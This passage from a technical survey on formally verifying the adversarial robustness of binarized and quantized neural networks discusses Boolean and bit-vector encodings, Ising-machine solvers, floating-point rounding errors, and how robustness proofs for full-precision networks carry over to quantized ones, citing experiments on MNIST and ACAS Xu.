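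*Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chip that stores the coefficients in memory and computes the energy there, which avoids moving data to a processor. Lowering the memory's voltage makes some stored bits flip at random. This noise helps the search escape poor solutions, and the chip gradually raises the voltage to let the search settle. The chip's solution doesn't need to satisfy every constraint, because a separate run of the network checks whether the suggested pixel changes alter the class.

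The largest network tested had 1,023 inputs and three hidden neurons, and an attacker could flip up to 256 pixels. The three networks' reported accuracies for telling apart the digits 0 and 1 were 16%, 70% and 56%, so two of them were close to or below chance. With 2,000 runs per query, simulated annealing found more successful attacks than the simulated chip on four of the six queries. The claimed 178-fold speedup and 1,538-fold reduction in power are projections from an earlier chip built for a different problem.

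*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an Ising machine only to propose activation patterns, which specify the piece of the activation function that each neuron uses. An ordinary linear program then checks whether any allowed input produces the proposed pattern. If none does, the method adds a constraint that rules out that pattern and many similar ones.

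This method covers step functions such as the sign function and is exact if the first stage is solved exactly. An Ising machine can't guarantee an exact solution to that stage because it can't show that it has tested every pattern. The experiments used ReLU, Hardtanh and sigmoid networks, not binarized ones. On a small ReLU network for classifying iris flowers, the Ising machine took 1.8 to 12 milliseconds per query, while Gurobi took 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds on the ordinary mixed-integer encoding.

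### Zero weights in each encoding

Several of these methods accept ternary weights without change, because a weight is a coefficient and a zero removes a term. The portfolio tool and BDD4BNN can also leave out inputs in hidden layers, but their output-layer formulas assume that two classes' weights differ by 0, 2 or −2, so these formulas would need something like the copied literals that Narodytska and colleagues introduced. The encoding of Singh and colleagues needs padding, because a ternary neuron rarely has exactly 2ᵐ − 1 non-zero weights. Adding constant inputs, some true and some false, would restore the required number and threshold.

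| Method | Exact? | Ternary weights |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou | Yes, if ε is small enough | No change |
| Mixed-integer programming | Yes, except for sums of exactly zero | No change |
| Portfolio of solvers | Yes | New output layer |
| Decision diagrams | Yes, including counts | New output layer |
| Polynomial relaxation | No, may fail to prove robustness | No change |
| Ising machine alone | No, can only find attacks | Extra constant inputs |
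| Ising machine with linear programs | Only if the first stage is exact | No change |

Zero weights should also make some of these methods faster. If only 40 of a neuron's 784 weights are non-zero, the simple bounds in the mixed-integer encoding shrink from ±784 to ±40. With a threshold at half the inputs, the neuron's decision diagram shrinks from about 154,000 nodes to 420. Lazarus and Kochenderfer suggest ternary networks as future work for this reason but didn't test any. The closest evidence is the CPLEX experiment by Narodytska and colleagues, in which sparse weights and stabilization helped.

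## How does the Boolean encoding handle activations of several bits?

A Boolean variable can distinguish only two activation values, so a neuron with five possible outputs needs several. Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó (2023), in *Formal verification for quantized neural networks*, use one variable for each threshold between neighbouring values. They keep the weights ternary, so each variable is the output of a reified cardinality constraint, as in a binary network. They hoped that extra activation levels would make networks more robust than binary ones while still letting logic-based solvers verify them.

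### One variable per threshold

With a bit-width of b, an activation takes one of 2^b + 1 evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1. The thresholds lie halfway between neighbouring levels, and a value exactly on a threshold rounds up. For b = 1, the levels are −1, 0 and 1. For b = 2, there are five levels, and four variables record which thresholds the neuron's normalized value has reached:

| Activation | At least −0.75 | At least −0.25 | At least 0.25 | At least 0.75 |
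|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | false | false | false | false |
| −0.5 | true | false | false | false |
| 0 | true | true | false | false |
| 0.5 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | true | true | true | true |

The name "bit-width" is slightly generous, since two bits of storage hold only four values.

If t of the variables are true, the activation is

x = t/2^(b − 1) − 1

For example, three true variables represent 3/2 − 1 = 0.5.

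Four variables have 16 combinations, but only the five in the table are valid. The neuron's own constraints rule out the other 11, because a value that reaches one threshold also reaches every lower one. Kovásznai and colleagues still suggest adding clauses that encode this order directly if they speed up propagation. For example, if a later layer forces the fourth variable to be true, the extra clauses let the solver derive immediately that the first three are true, rather than only after enough of the neuron's inputs are fixed.

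### Deriving the count

The derivation starts from the same batch normalization as before, with scale α, shift γ, mean μ and standard deviation σ. The output variable for threshold T is true when the normalized sum is at least T. If α is positive, this means that the weighted inputs, without the bias, must sum to at least

C = μ + σ(T − γ)/α − bias

A binary neuron has the single threshold T = 0, which gives the earlier formula for C.

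The encoding then multiplies both sides by 2^(b − 1) and replaces each input with its Boolean variables. An input with weight +1 contributes t − 2^(b − 1), where t is the number of its variables that are true. An input with weight −1 contributes 2^(b − 1) − t, which equals f − 2^(b − 1), where f = 2^b − t is the number of its variables that are false. An input with weight 0 contributes nothing.

So the encoding counts true variables for positive weights and false variables for negative weights, and subtracts 2^(b − 1) for each of the n non-zero weights. The output variable is true exactly when the count is at least

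D = 2^(b − 1) × (C + n), rounded up.

Kovásznai and colleagues write D in a longer but equivalent form, with separate terms for the sum of the weights and the number of negative weights. For b = 0, D becomes (C + n)/2, the threshold k of a binary neuron. If α is negative, the inequality flips and D rounds down, as before.

For a neuron with b = 2, weights 1, 0 and −1, and no bias or batch normalization, C equals T and n is 2. For the threshold −0.75, D is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, which rounds up to 3. The other three thresholds give 4, 5 and 6. The four output variables are therefore true when the number of true variables in x1 plus the number of false variables in x3 is at least 3, 4, 5 and 6, respectively.

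If x1 is 0.5 and x3 is 0, x1 has three true variables and x3 has two false ones. The count is 5, so the first three output variables are true and the fourth is false. This represents 0.5, which matches the direct calculation, 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The encoding also handles clamping without extra constraints. If x1 is 1 and x3 is −1, the sum is 1 − (−1) = 2, which is outside the allowed range. The count is 8, so all four output variables are true and the output is 1.

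The same approach works for any activation function that rises in steps, because each step corresponds to a threshold on the weighted sum. For example, a fixed-point neuron may divide its weighted sum s by 2^k, round down and clamp the result. Its output is then at least q exactly when s is at least q × 2^k. With ternary weights, the neuron's constraints are also plain counts.

### The first and last layers

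The 2023 paper spells out the encoding only for hidden layers. In the network it tests, each pixel first goes through batch normalization and the same five-level rounding, so it also becomes four Boolean variables. For binary inputs, Kovásznai and colleagues represented the change to a pixel as a small unsigned integer in their 2021 portfolio tool, and the same method extends to several thresholds. Suppose a pixel has grey level 100, the radius is 5, and the thresholds are at grey levels 40, 98, 150 and 210. The altered pixel is 95 + u, with u between 0 and 10. It always passes the first threshold, passes the second when u is at least 3, and never passes the last two, so only the second of its four variables can change.

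The output layer needs repeated literals, as it did with binary activations. In the earlier example, one class had weights 1, 0 and bias 0.5, and the other had weights −1, −1 and bias −0.1. The first class scores at least as high when 2x0 + x1 ≥ −0.6. With five activation levels, twice the number of true variables for x0 plus the number for x1 must be at least 2 × (−0.6 + 3) = 4.8, or 5 after rounding up. If x0 is 0 and x1 is −0.5, the count is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which meets the bound, and the first class does score higher, with 0.5 against 0.4.

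### What the experiment found

Kovásznai and colleagues trained one network on MNIST, with b = 2 and three hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons, and it reached 91% accuracy. They picked 20 correctly classified images at random and searched for adversarial inputs at radii of 1, 3 and 5 grey levels, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per query. Their tool can run SAT, SMT and other constraint solvers, and MiniCARD gave the best results. MiniCARD timed out on one image at radius 3 and found an adversarial input in each of the other 59 queries.

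The query that timed out must have an adversarial input too, because MiniCARD found an attack on every image at radius 1, and any change allowed at radius 1 is also allowed at radius 3. For the same reason, the queries at radii 3 and 5 measure only the solver's speed and add no information about the network's robustness.

The experiment therefore shows that the encoding can be used to find attacks, but it includes no proof of robustness, and the running times are a poor guide to how long a proof would take.

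The network was fragile. If the 20 images are a representative sample, then with 95% confidence it is robust at a radius of one grey level on at most about 14% of the images it classifies correctly. By comparison, the sparsest ternary MNIST network of Narodytska and colleagues was probably robust at radius 5 on at least 82 of 100 images.

This is weak evidence against multi-bit activations in general, because it comes from a single network that wasn't very accurate. The group's 2021 binary networks reached 93% and 94%. Even ensembles of five purely linear classifiers reached 92.6% in a later study, *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles* (Kovács, Gunics and colleagues, 2025).

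The trained network and the formula may also differ. The training code printed in the 2023 paper rounds weights and activations but doesn't clamp them to the range from −1 to 1, as the paper's definition does. If the experiment used this code, an activation could be 1.5 in the trained network and 1 in the formula. Running the trained network on the adversarial inputs would show whether it misclassifies them, but the paper doesn't mention such a check.

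Kovásznai and colleagues planned to add convolutional layers and run more thorough experiments. *Items where Author is "Kovásznai, Gergely"* (2025), from the Hungarian academy's repository REAL, does not include such a paper among its eight items, but the list may be incomplete. The 2025 study of ensembles, which Kovásznai co-wrote, uses Marabou on ordinary ReLU networks instead, and Marabou ran out of memory on every convolutional ensemble. Kovács and colleagues also report a few false counterexamples, in which the scores differed by less than the tolerance of 0.001. The Boolean encoding avoids this problem because it compares whole numbers.

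### Why MiniCARD suits these constraints

Liffiton and Maglalang's *A Cardinality Solver* describes how MiniCARD extends a standard SAT technique called watched literals. For the constraint "at least 5 of 8", the solver watches six literals that aren't false. If one of them becomes false, it looks for a replacement. If there is none, the remaining five must all be true. MiniCARD can ignore the constraint until a watched literal becomes false, whereas MiniSatCS updates its counts every time an input gets a value.

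As before, the encoding adds copies of the output literal, which MiniCARD counts separately, as Liffiton and Maglalang explain in *MiniCARD*, the solver's documentation. In the worked example, the third output variable, o, is true when at least 5 of 8 literals are true. Two constraints encode this. At least 5 of the 8 literals and five copies of not-o must be true, and at least 4 of the 8 negated literals and four copies of o must be true. The two constraints contain 25 literals in total, so the neuron's four output variables need 100, compared with 7 for the same neuron with binary activations.

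Other solvers could also accept these constraints. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* describes an input format that uses one line for each binary neuron, containing its literals, threshold and output variable, so a five-level neuron would take four lines. A solver that also produces checkable proofs would be especially useful for robust images, which the 2023 experiment lacked.

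### How fast the formula grows

Each additional activation bit doubles the number of variables per activation, and therefore both the number of literals in each constraint and the number of constraints per neuron. The table shows the effect for a neuron with 100 non-zero weights, before adding copies of the output literals.

| Bit-width b | Levels | Literals per constraint | Constraints | Literals in total |
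|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary) | 2 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| 2 | 5 | 400 | 4 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 17 | 1,600 | 16 | 25,600 |
| 8 | 257 | 25,600 | 256 | 6,553,600 |

All of a neuron's constraints count the same literals, so if the solver needs clauses, one sequential counter can supply all the outputs. But the counter grows quadratically, so it is about 16 times larger for b = 2 than for binary activations. In 2021, Kovásznai and colleagues couldn't use the counter's output directly because the PySAT library gave no access to it. They had to split each neuron into two constraints before translating them into clauses.

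Sparse weights can offset part of this growth. If only 5% of the weights are non-zero, a constraint for b = 4 has 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 literals per input, fewer than the one per input in a dense binary neuron. At the same sparsity, each of the 256 constraints for a neuron with b = 8 would have about 13 literals per input. Kovásznai and colleagues chose ternary weights partly to get sparse networks, but they don't report how many weights were zero.

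### Weights larger than one

If weights can be larger than 1 in magnitude, the count must be weighted. Suppose a neuron with b = 2 has weights 3 and −2. Each true variable of the first input counts three times, and each false variable of the second counts twice. The derivation still works if n is the sum of the weights' magnitudes, here 5, so the four thresholds are 9, 10, 11 and 12. If both inputs are 0.5, the weighted count is 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11 and the output is 0.5, which matches the direct calculation, 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5.

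The result is a pseudo-Boolean constraint rather than a cardinality constraint. Repeating literals turns it back into a count, which works for small weights. Liffiton and Maglalang found in preliminary tests that even a trivial translation of pseudo-Boolean constraints into counts outperformed several dedicated solvers. But an 8-bit weight can require up to 128 copies of each literal. With 256 variables per activation, a single input could add 32,768 literals to one constraint.

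*A Cardinal Improvement to Pseudo-Boolean Solving* (2020) describes two other approaches. Tools such as MiniSat+ translate the weighted sum into clauses, while other solvers keep the inequality and derive new inequalities from it. Both avoid the copies, but neither reduces the number of variables per activation.

Storing activations as ordinary binary numbers would reduce the number of Boolean variables, since 257 levels need only 9 bits. The inputs would remain easy to handle, because each bit gets a larger coefficient. The outputs would be harder to encode because a binary digit doesn't correspond to a single threshold. For example, the lowest digit switches between 0 and 1 at every level. The encoding would therefore need arithmetic to compute the output, such as with adders in a bit-vector solver or integer variables in a linear program.

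Zhang and colleagues built decision diagrams for binary networks but consider them hard to extend to multi-bit networks because the number of possible values is too large. For multi-bit weights, they used integer programming instead.

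## Can a proof about the full-precision network be carried over?

A robustness proof for the full-precision network often doesn't carry over to the quantized one, because rounding errors can change the predicted class when two scores are close. Giacobbe and colleagues showed that quantization can remove robustness or create it, and that a network can lose robustness when it is quantized with one more bit. Carrying proofs over would be convenient because verifiers for ordinary ReLU networks are more mature than those for multi-bit networks.

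### A network that gets worse with an extra bit

Their example has one input and two output scores. The second score is simply the input. The first starts as a constant, passes through several neurons, and gets rounded towards zero at each step:

| Step | 1 fractional bit | 2 fractional bits | 3 fractional bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
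| Multiply by −1, add 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Multiply by 8 (first score) | 4 | 2 | 3 |

One fractional bit stores every weight exactly, so the differences come only from rounding the activations. With three bits nothing needs rounding, so the last column also applies to the full-precision network.

Suppose the input is 3/2, which belongs to the first class, and can change by up to 1. The second score can then reach 5/2, which beats the first score with two fractional bits but not with one or three. The network is therefore robust with one fractional bit, vulnerable with two, and robust again with three.

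The pattern is reversed for an input of 9/2 that belongs to the second class and can change by up to 2. The second score can fall to 5/2, which is above 2 but below 3 and 4, so only the two-bit version is robust. Attacks don't always transfer either. Changing the input to 7/2 makes the one-bit version misclassify it, but the three-bit version still classifies it correctly.

### How often proofs transferred on MNIST

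Giacobbe and colleagues then trained an MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons in floating point and rounded it to between 6 and 10 bits. They checked the quantized versions with an exact bit-vector encoding and the real-valued version with Reluplex, an SMT-based verifier. They used 300 test images, 200 at a radius of 1 grey level and 100 at a radius of 2. At least one method timed out on 56 images, leaving 244 for the comparison. The table converts their percentages into numbers of images.

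| Bits | Accuracy | Both robust | Only real-valued robust | Only quantized robust | Neither robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 162 | 61 | 8 | 13 |
| 7 | 91.8% | 207 | 16 | 4 | 17 |
| 8 | 92.2% | 216 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| 9 | 94.3% | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 95.5% | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The real-valued network was robust on 223 images. Carrying those proofs over to the quantized network would have given the wrong answer for 61 of them at 6 bits, but for only one at 9 or 10 bits.

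Most of the failures at 6 bits are probably images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. The 6-bit network misclassifies about 65 of the 244 unaltered images. If the paper counts these as not robust, as its figures suggest, they make up at least 52 of the 61 failures.

The share of robust images never fell as the number of bits rose. It went from 69.7% at 6 bits to 91.4% at 9 and stayed there at 10. However, Giacobbe and colleagues mention individual images that were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10. They don't say how many, but the counts in the table imply that three to five images were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9.

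Specific attacks transferred less reliably than the verdicts did. At 10 bits, 20 images were vulnerable in both the full-precision and quantized networks, but for about four of them, the attack that Reluplex found didn't fool the quantized network.

### Why more bits helped in the QVIP experiments

When testing QVIP, an integer-programming verifier, Zhang and colleagues found that extra bits made networks more robust. They trained three MNIST architectures at 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits each. All 12 networks had accuracies between 96.8% and 97.6%, but those with more bits were generally robust on more images at the same radius. For one architecture, the largest radius at which an image was still robust averaged 5 grey levels with 4 bits and 9 with 6 bits. These averages cover only the images for which QVIP finished in time, which were 59 out of 100 with 4 bits and 68 out of 100 with 6 bits.

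Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result to training. Giacobbe and colleagues used post-training quantization, which rounds a network after training. The QVIP networks came from quantization-aware training, in which the network computes with rounded numbers while it learns, so its weights can adapt to the rounding.

This explains why the QVIP networks stayed accurate at 4 bits. In the post-training experiment, accuracy and robustness fell together, and the share of robust images was always 3 to 5 percentage points below accuracy. The QVIP comparison is therefore better evidence that the number of bits affects robustness separately from accuracy.

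But the two findings can be reconciled without considering the training method. Zhang and colleagues compare totals, and the totals of Giacobbe and colleagues also rose with more bits. The non-monotonic behaviour concerns individual images, which can go against the trend. This may well happen with quantization-aware training too, since training at each bit width produces different weights.

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) later also found the upward trend with post-training quantization. It compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of one MNIST network on 30 images at radii of 3, 5 and 7. The 8-bit version was more robust, and the 4-bit version lost more of its robustness as the radius grew.

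### Floating-point rounding can also break a proof

A proof over the real numbers may not hold even for the unquantized network, because that network runs in floating point. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked small convolutional networks that the exact verifier MIPVerify had verified as robust at particular images.

One attack on MIPVerify first darkens an image until the verifier can only just prove the network robust on it. The attack then uses the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer. Finally, it makes random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels until rounding errors make the network give a wrong answer.

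The attack was tested on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using five ways of computing convolutions in the PyTorch library. It succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, and at least once for every implementation. With Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, it worked in half of the cases. Because the search looks for borderline images, these rates don't show how often a proof about an ordinary test image is wrong.

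Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested ordinary images with a more cautious method. The method bounds how quickly the predicted class's lead can shrink as the image changes, and certifies the image if the lead is too large to vanish at that rate within the radius, measured here in Euclidean distance. At standard radii, Murray found no false certificates for test images on three normally trained networks.

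Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the original signal. The network still had 98.3% accuracy and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images, but Murray found attacks on 24 of the accepted images.

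Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary guarantees nothing unless someone has bounded the rounding error. One of their suggestions is to quantize the network. If all activations and weights are multiples of 1/16, every product of an activation and a weight is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the accumulated error stays below 1/512, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 removes the error.

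*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers should model the deployed network, including the order of its operations and its rounding rules. This is easier for fixed-point networks because integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as nothing overflows.

### Making room for the difference

A real-valued proof can still be useful if it comes with a margin. Suppose a verifier shows that the correct class leads every other class by at least some amount for all allowed inputs. If someone also bounds how much quantization changes each score, then

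quantized lead ≥ original lead − largest fall in the correct score − largest rise in the rival's score

The proof carries over if the right-hand side is positive for every rival. A yes-or-no proof of robustness isn't enough, because it doesn't show how large the lead is. The bounds on the scores must also hold for every allowed input, not just the original image.

Murray uses the same idea for floating-point rounding and requires a slightly larger lead before certifying an image. This stricter requirement only slightly reduced the number of images certified on most of the networks, but the reduction was larger on CIFAR-10. Quantization to 4 or 8 bits causes much larger errors, so tight bounds matter more.

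### How QEBVerif bounds the difference

Subtracting one network's output range from the other's gives poor bounds on their difference, because it compares the networks on different inputs when only their difference on the same input matters. In QEBVerif's worked example, a hidden neuron has weights 1.2 and −0.2, which become 1.25 and −0.25 after quantization to 4 bits. Over the allowed inputs, its output lies between 0.36 and 0.92 in the original network and, by interval analysis, between 0.25 and 1 in the quantized one. Subtracting the first range from the second gives a difference between −0.67 and 0.64.

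QEBVerif instead tracks the difference itself from layer to layer. For each neuron, it adds up

quantized weight × difference in the input + difference in the weight × original input

over all the inputs, then adds the difference in the bias and up to half a rounding step in either direction. For the example neuron, the result lies between −0.194 and 0.133. Most of that width comes from the rounding step, which contributes 0.125 on each side. A more precise symbolic version keeps the bounds as formulas in the network's inputs for as long as possible, so that errors can partly cancel.

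At the output of the example network, the simple version gives a difference between −0.245 and 0.118. There are only 49 allowed inputs, and computing both networks' outputs on all of them gives a true range of −0.152 to 0.002. Now suppose that two classes in a classifier both had these error ranges:

| Original lead | Lead left with the propagated bound | Lead left with the true range |
|---|---|---|
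| 0.5 | at least 0.138 | at least 0.346 |
| 0.2 | no guarantee | at least 0.046 |
| 0.1 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

With a lead of 0.5, the fast bound is enough to transfer the proof. With a lead of 0.2, the proof transfers only if a slower method finds a tighter bound. With a lead of 0.1, even the exact error range of each score is too wide to transfer the proof. The quantized network might still be robust, because the worst errors in the two scores may not occur on the same input.

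When propagation fails to prove a chosen error bound, QEBVerif encodes both networks as one mixed-integer program and uses Gurobi to check whether any allowed input makes the difference reach that bound. QEBVerif is therefore exact for questions about the error, but the transfer of robustness proofs is still incomplete, as the lead of 0.1 shows.

The next table gives the average width of the error range for the predicted class on MNIST at a radius of 3 grey levels. The QEBVerif columns show results from its symbolic version, without the mixed-integer program.

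| Hidden layers | Subtracting ranges, 8 bits | QEBVerif, 4 bits | QEBVerif, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 neurons | 7.95 | 3.14 | 1.02 |
| 2 × 100 | 24.6 | 7.11 | 2.14 |
| 3 × 100 | 55.4 | 14.9 | 3.48 |
| 2 × 512 | 32.4 | 11.1 | 2.39 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 226 | 50.3 | 6.20 |

If a rival class has the same error range, the proof carries over only if the predicted class's original lead exceeds this width. For the largest network, the lead must be more than 6 at 8 bits and more than 50 at 4 bits. The experiments bound only the predicted class's score, so carrying a proof over would also require a bound for each rival.

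Zhang and colleagues tested the full method on the four smaller MNIST networks and on one network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, at 4 to 10 bits. Propagation alone proved the chosen error bound in 60% of about 2,700 tasks. Adding the mixed-integer program raised the share of tasks settled within an hour to 86%, and giving Gurobi the propagated differences as extra constraints raised it to 89%.

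However, the mixed-integer program encodes the whole quantized network as well as the original, so it isn't clear why solving it should be easier than checking the quantized network's robustness directly. Carrying over a proof makes most sense when fast propagation is enough, or when one proof about the original network can be reused for several quantized versions.

### What zonotopes add

In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) try to improve the fast stage. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of noise terms that range from −1 to 1. Neurons can share noise terms, so a zonotope, unlike separate intervals, represents how their values vary together.

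Rounding and clamping together form a staircase function with flat ends. Debbas and colleagues enclose it between two parallel lines, which adds one noise term per neuron instead of the two that handling the operations separately would add. A constrained version also rules out impossible values, such as outputs below zero, and uses linear programs to compute the final bounds.

The tests used 10 ACAS Xu networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. All were centred on a single input point. The table shows the average width of the error range over all outputs, with the radius in steps of 1/256.

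| Radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175 | 112 | 74 |
| 19 | 512 | 327 | 194 |
| 26 | 1,108 | 706 | 435 |

Constrained zonotopes gave much tighter bounds than QEBVerif at the two smallest radii, but QEBVerif's bounds were tighter at radii of 13 and above. The advantage of constrained zonotopes comes mainly from coarse quantization. At a radius of 6, the bounds with 6 bits were 5.1 wide for constrained zonotopes and 34.3 for QEBVerif, but with 10 bits they were 3.7 for constrained zonotopes and 2.8 for QEBVerif. Plain zonotopes took about 2 milliseconds on average, constrained zonotopes 0.4 seconds and QEBVerif 0.6 seconds. The comparison leaves out QEBVerif's mixed-integer stage, which could tighten its bounds but would take more time.

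A more basic limitation of the zonotope method for transferring robustness proofs is that Debbas and colleagues analyse the full-precision and quantized networks separately and then subtract the results. The error range would therefore have a positive width even if quantization changed nothing, which probably explains why their bounds at a radius of 19 differ by less than 0.3% between bit widths. They also tried sharing the input noise terms between the networks, but the average width was almost the same.

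If the two networks are analyzed separately, a proof can transfer only if the quantized network's zonotope already shows that the correct class keeps the highest score, which makes the proof about the original network unnecessary.

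## How are multi-bit networks verified with bit-vector solvers?

A verifier can encode the quantized network's integer arithmetic and give it to a bit-vector solver, instead of carrying over a proof. Giacobbe and colleagues introduced the first such exact method for multi-bit networks. A typical query about a small MNIST network took between 18 minutes and nine hours, depending on the number of bits. Henzinger and colleagues later reduced the median time to 5 seconds on a 6-bit network with the same layers, mostly by using interval analysis to remove cases that can't occur.

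### From integers to clauses

*Bit-Precise CHC Satisfiability Using Theory-Modular Reasoning* (2026) formally defines bit-vector addition and multiplication as taking two vectors of the same width and returning a vector of that width. The encoder therefore has to widen the numbers before adding them, or a large sum will lose its top bits.

Bit-blasting replaces each operation with a circuit that a chip might use for it. An addition circuit works from right to left, like addition by hand. At each position, it adds one bit from each number and the carry from the previous position. The result bit is true when an odd number of these three bits are true, which takes eight clauses. The new carry is true when at least two of them are true, which takes six clauses, as in the earlier binary neuron example, so each position needs 14 clauses in total.

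A multiplication circuit adds shifted copies of a number. For example, 3x is x + 2x, and doubling x only moves its bits one place left. If x is 5, the circuit adds 0101 and 1010 to get 1111, or 15. A product of two unknown 8-bit numbers needs eight such copies. But the weights of a trained network are constants, so the circuit needs only one copy for each 1 in a weight's binary form, and ternary weights need no multiplication.

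The additions alone still produce a large formula. Both groups tested MNIST networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, so the first layer has 50,176 weights. With 6-bit numbers, each sum needs about 23 bits, which gives roughly 16 million clauses for that layer before simplification. The solver can also infer little from the clauses for the result bits, because three of the four bits involved must be fixed before it can derive the last one.

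### The first encoding

Giacobbe and colleagues represent each neuron with three bit-vector variables, which hold the full weighted sum, the value after the shift and the bias, and the clamped output. They encode the clamp as a nested "if" that returns 0 if the second variable's sign bit is set, the maximum if that variable is at least the maximum, and the variable's own value otherwise.

They describe rounding towards zero, but their formula uses an arithmetic shift, which rounds down. For example, a sum of −5 shifted by two bits is −1.25 before rounding, which becomes −1 by the description and −2 by the formula. They add the bias after the shift, so with a bias of 3 the neuron outputs 2 or 1, respectively. The formula is correct for a device that also uses an arithmetic shift. Henzinger and colleagues add the bias before the shift, and the clamp then turns any negative result into 0, so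 the difference doesn't affect hidden neurons in their encoding.

The order of the additions mattered much more. A processor usually adds the products one at a time to a running total, so the first of 784 products passes through 783 additions. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum into two halves, split each half again, and so on. In this balanced tree, every product passes through at most 10 additions. The table shows the median time per query with Boolector and a limit of 16 hours.

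| Bits | Running total | Balanced tree |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 h 25 min | 18 min |
| 7 | timeout | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | timeout | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | timeout | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | timeout | 8 h 58 min |

They say the trend doubles with each extra bit. The overall increase was a little steeper, at 30 times over four bits, and the step from 6 to 7 bits alone was nearly a fivefold increase.

Giacobbe and colleagues don't explain why the tree helps. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, attribute the benefit to smaller formulas, but adding 784 products takes 783 additions in any order. The tree more likely helps because it shortens the chains of additions. When the solver tries a value for one bit of a product, the consequences reach the total after a few additions rather than hundreds.

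Boolector was the only solver that could handle the 6-bit network. The SMT solvers Z3 and Yices ran out of time and CVC4 ran out of memory, regardless of the order of the additions. These results are several years old, and CVC4's successor, cvc5, might do better today because it has a new bit-blasting engine that uses the SAT solver CaDiCaL.

Giacobbe and colleagues also tried a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. At 6 bits, they proved robustness for 99% of the tested images, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, every query timed out.

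### What the exact answers were good for

The slow queries found attacks that a faster method missed. Giacobbe and colleagues ran a gradient-based attack designed for quantized networks on the 244 images for which they had exact answers. It failed on four of about 33 vulnerable images at 7 bits, but succeeded on every vulnerable image at 10 bits, presumably because the gradient is a better guide when the rounding steps are small.

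They also used the encoding to check a network that predicts students' exam grades out of 100. The formula contains two copies of the network, with inputs that differ only in the student's gender, and is satisfiable if the two predictions can differ by more than a chosen amount. Raising that amount until the formula becomes unsatisfiable gives the largest possible gap. It was 22 points at 6 bits, 17 at 7 bits and 15 at 9 and 10 bits, while the average error on test data stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points. Measuring test error would therefore not have revealed the wider gap at 6 bits. These gaps are worst cases over all possible students, so the pair with the largest gap may not resemble anyone in the data.

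### Three ways to simplify the formula

Henzinger and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, and so probably harder than SAT. They also keep the balanced tree and add three simplifications, two of which rely on interval analysis. Interval bounds usually get wider with each layer, but the clamps in a quantized network limit how wide they can get.

Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and −2 and bias 1. It shifts its sum right by 2 bits, then clamps the result to the range from 0 to 3. If the first input lies between 4 and 6 and the second between 1 and 3, the smallest sum is 3 × 4 − 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, and the largest is 3 × 6 − 2 × 1 + 1 = 17. After the shift, the value lies between 1 and 4.

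The encoder can drop the lower clamp because the value can't be negative. It must keep the upper clamp because the value can be 4. If the first input could be at most 5, the largest sum would be 14, which shifts to 3, and the encoder could drop both clamps. If the value were always at least 3, the neuron's output would always be 3.

The published list of cases appears to contain a misprint. In the printed version, the encoder drops both clamps whenever the upper bound is at least 0 and the lower bound is at most the maximum. The example neuron meets that condition, so it could output 4. The condition should be that the lower bound is at least 0 and the upper bound is at most the maximum.

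**Using fewer bits.** Without knowing the bounds, the encoder must allow for the largest sum that n products of k-bit numbers could produce. This takes

2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits, rounded up,

which is 10 for two products of 4-bit numbers. With a lower bound l and an upper bound u, it needs only

1 + log₂(max(|l|, |u|) + 1) bits, rounded up.

For the range from 7 to 17, this is 1 + log₂(18), which rounds up to 6 bits. Six signed bits can hold integers from −32 to 31, while five can only hold integers up to 15.

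**Reusing multiplications.** An input goes to every neuron in the next layer, so the formula multiplies it by many different weights. If another neuron gives the first input a weight of 6, the encoder can shift the 3x it already has one place to the left. It can also reuse a product when two weights are equal, or negate it when they differ only in sign. The binary-network method of Cheng and colleagues shares partial sums between neurons, but that rarely works with many-bit weights because two neurons seldom have the same weights on several inputs.

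### How much faster the queries became

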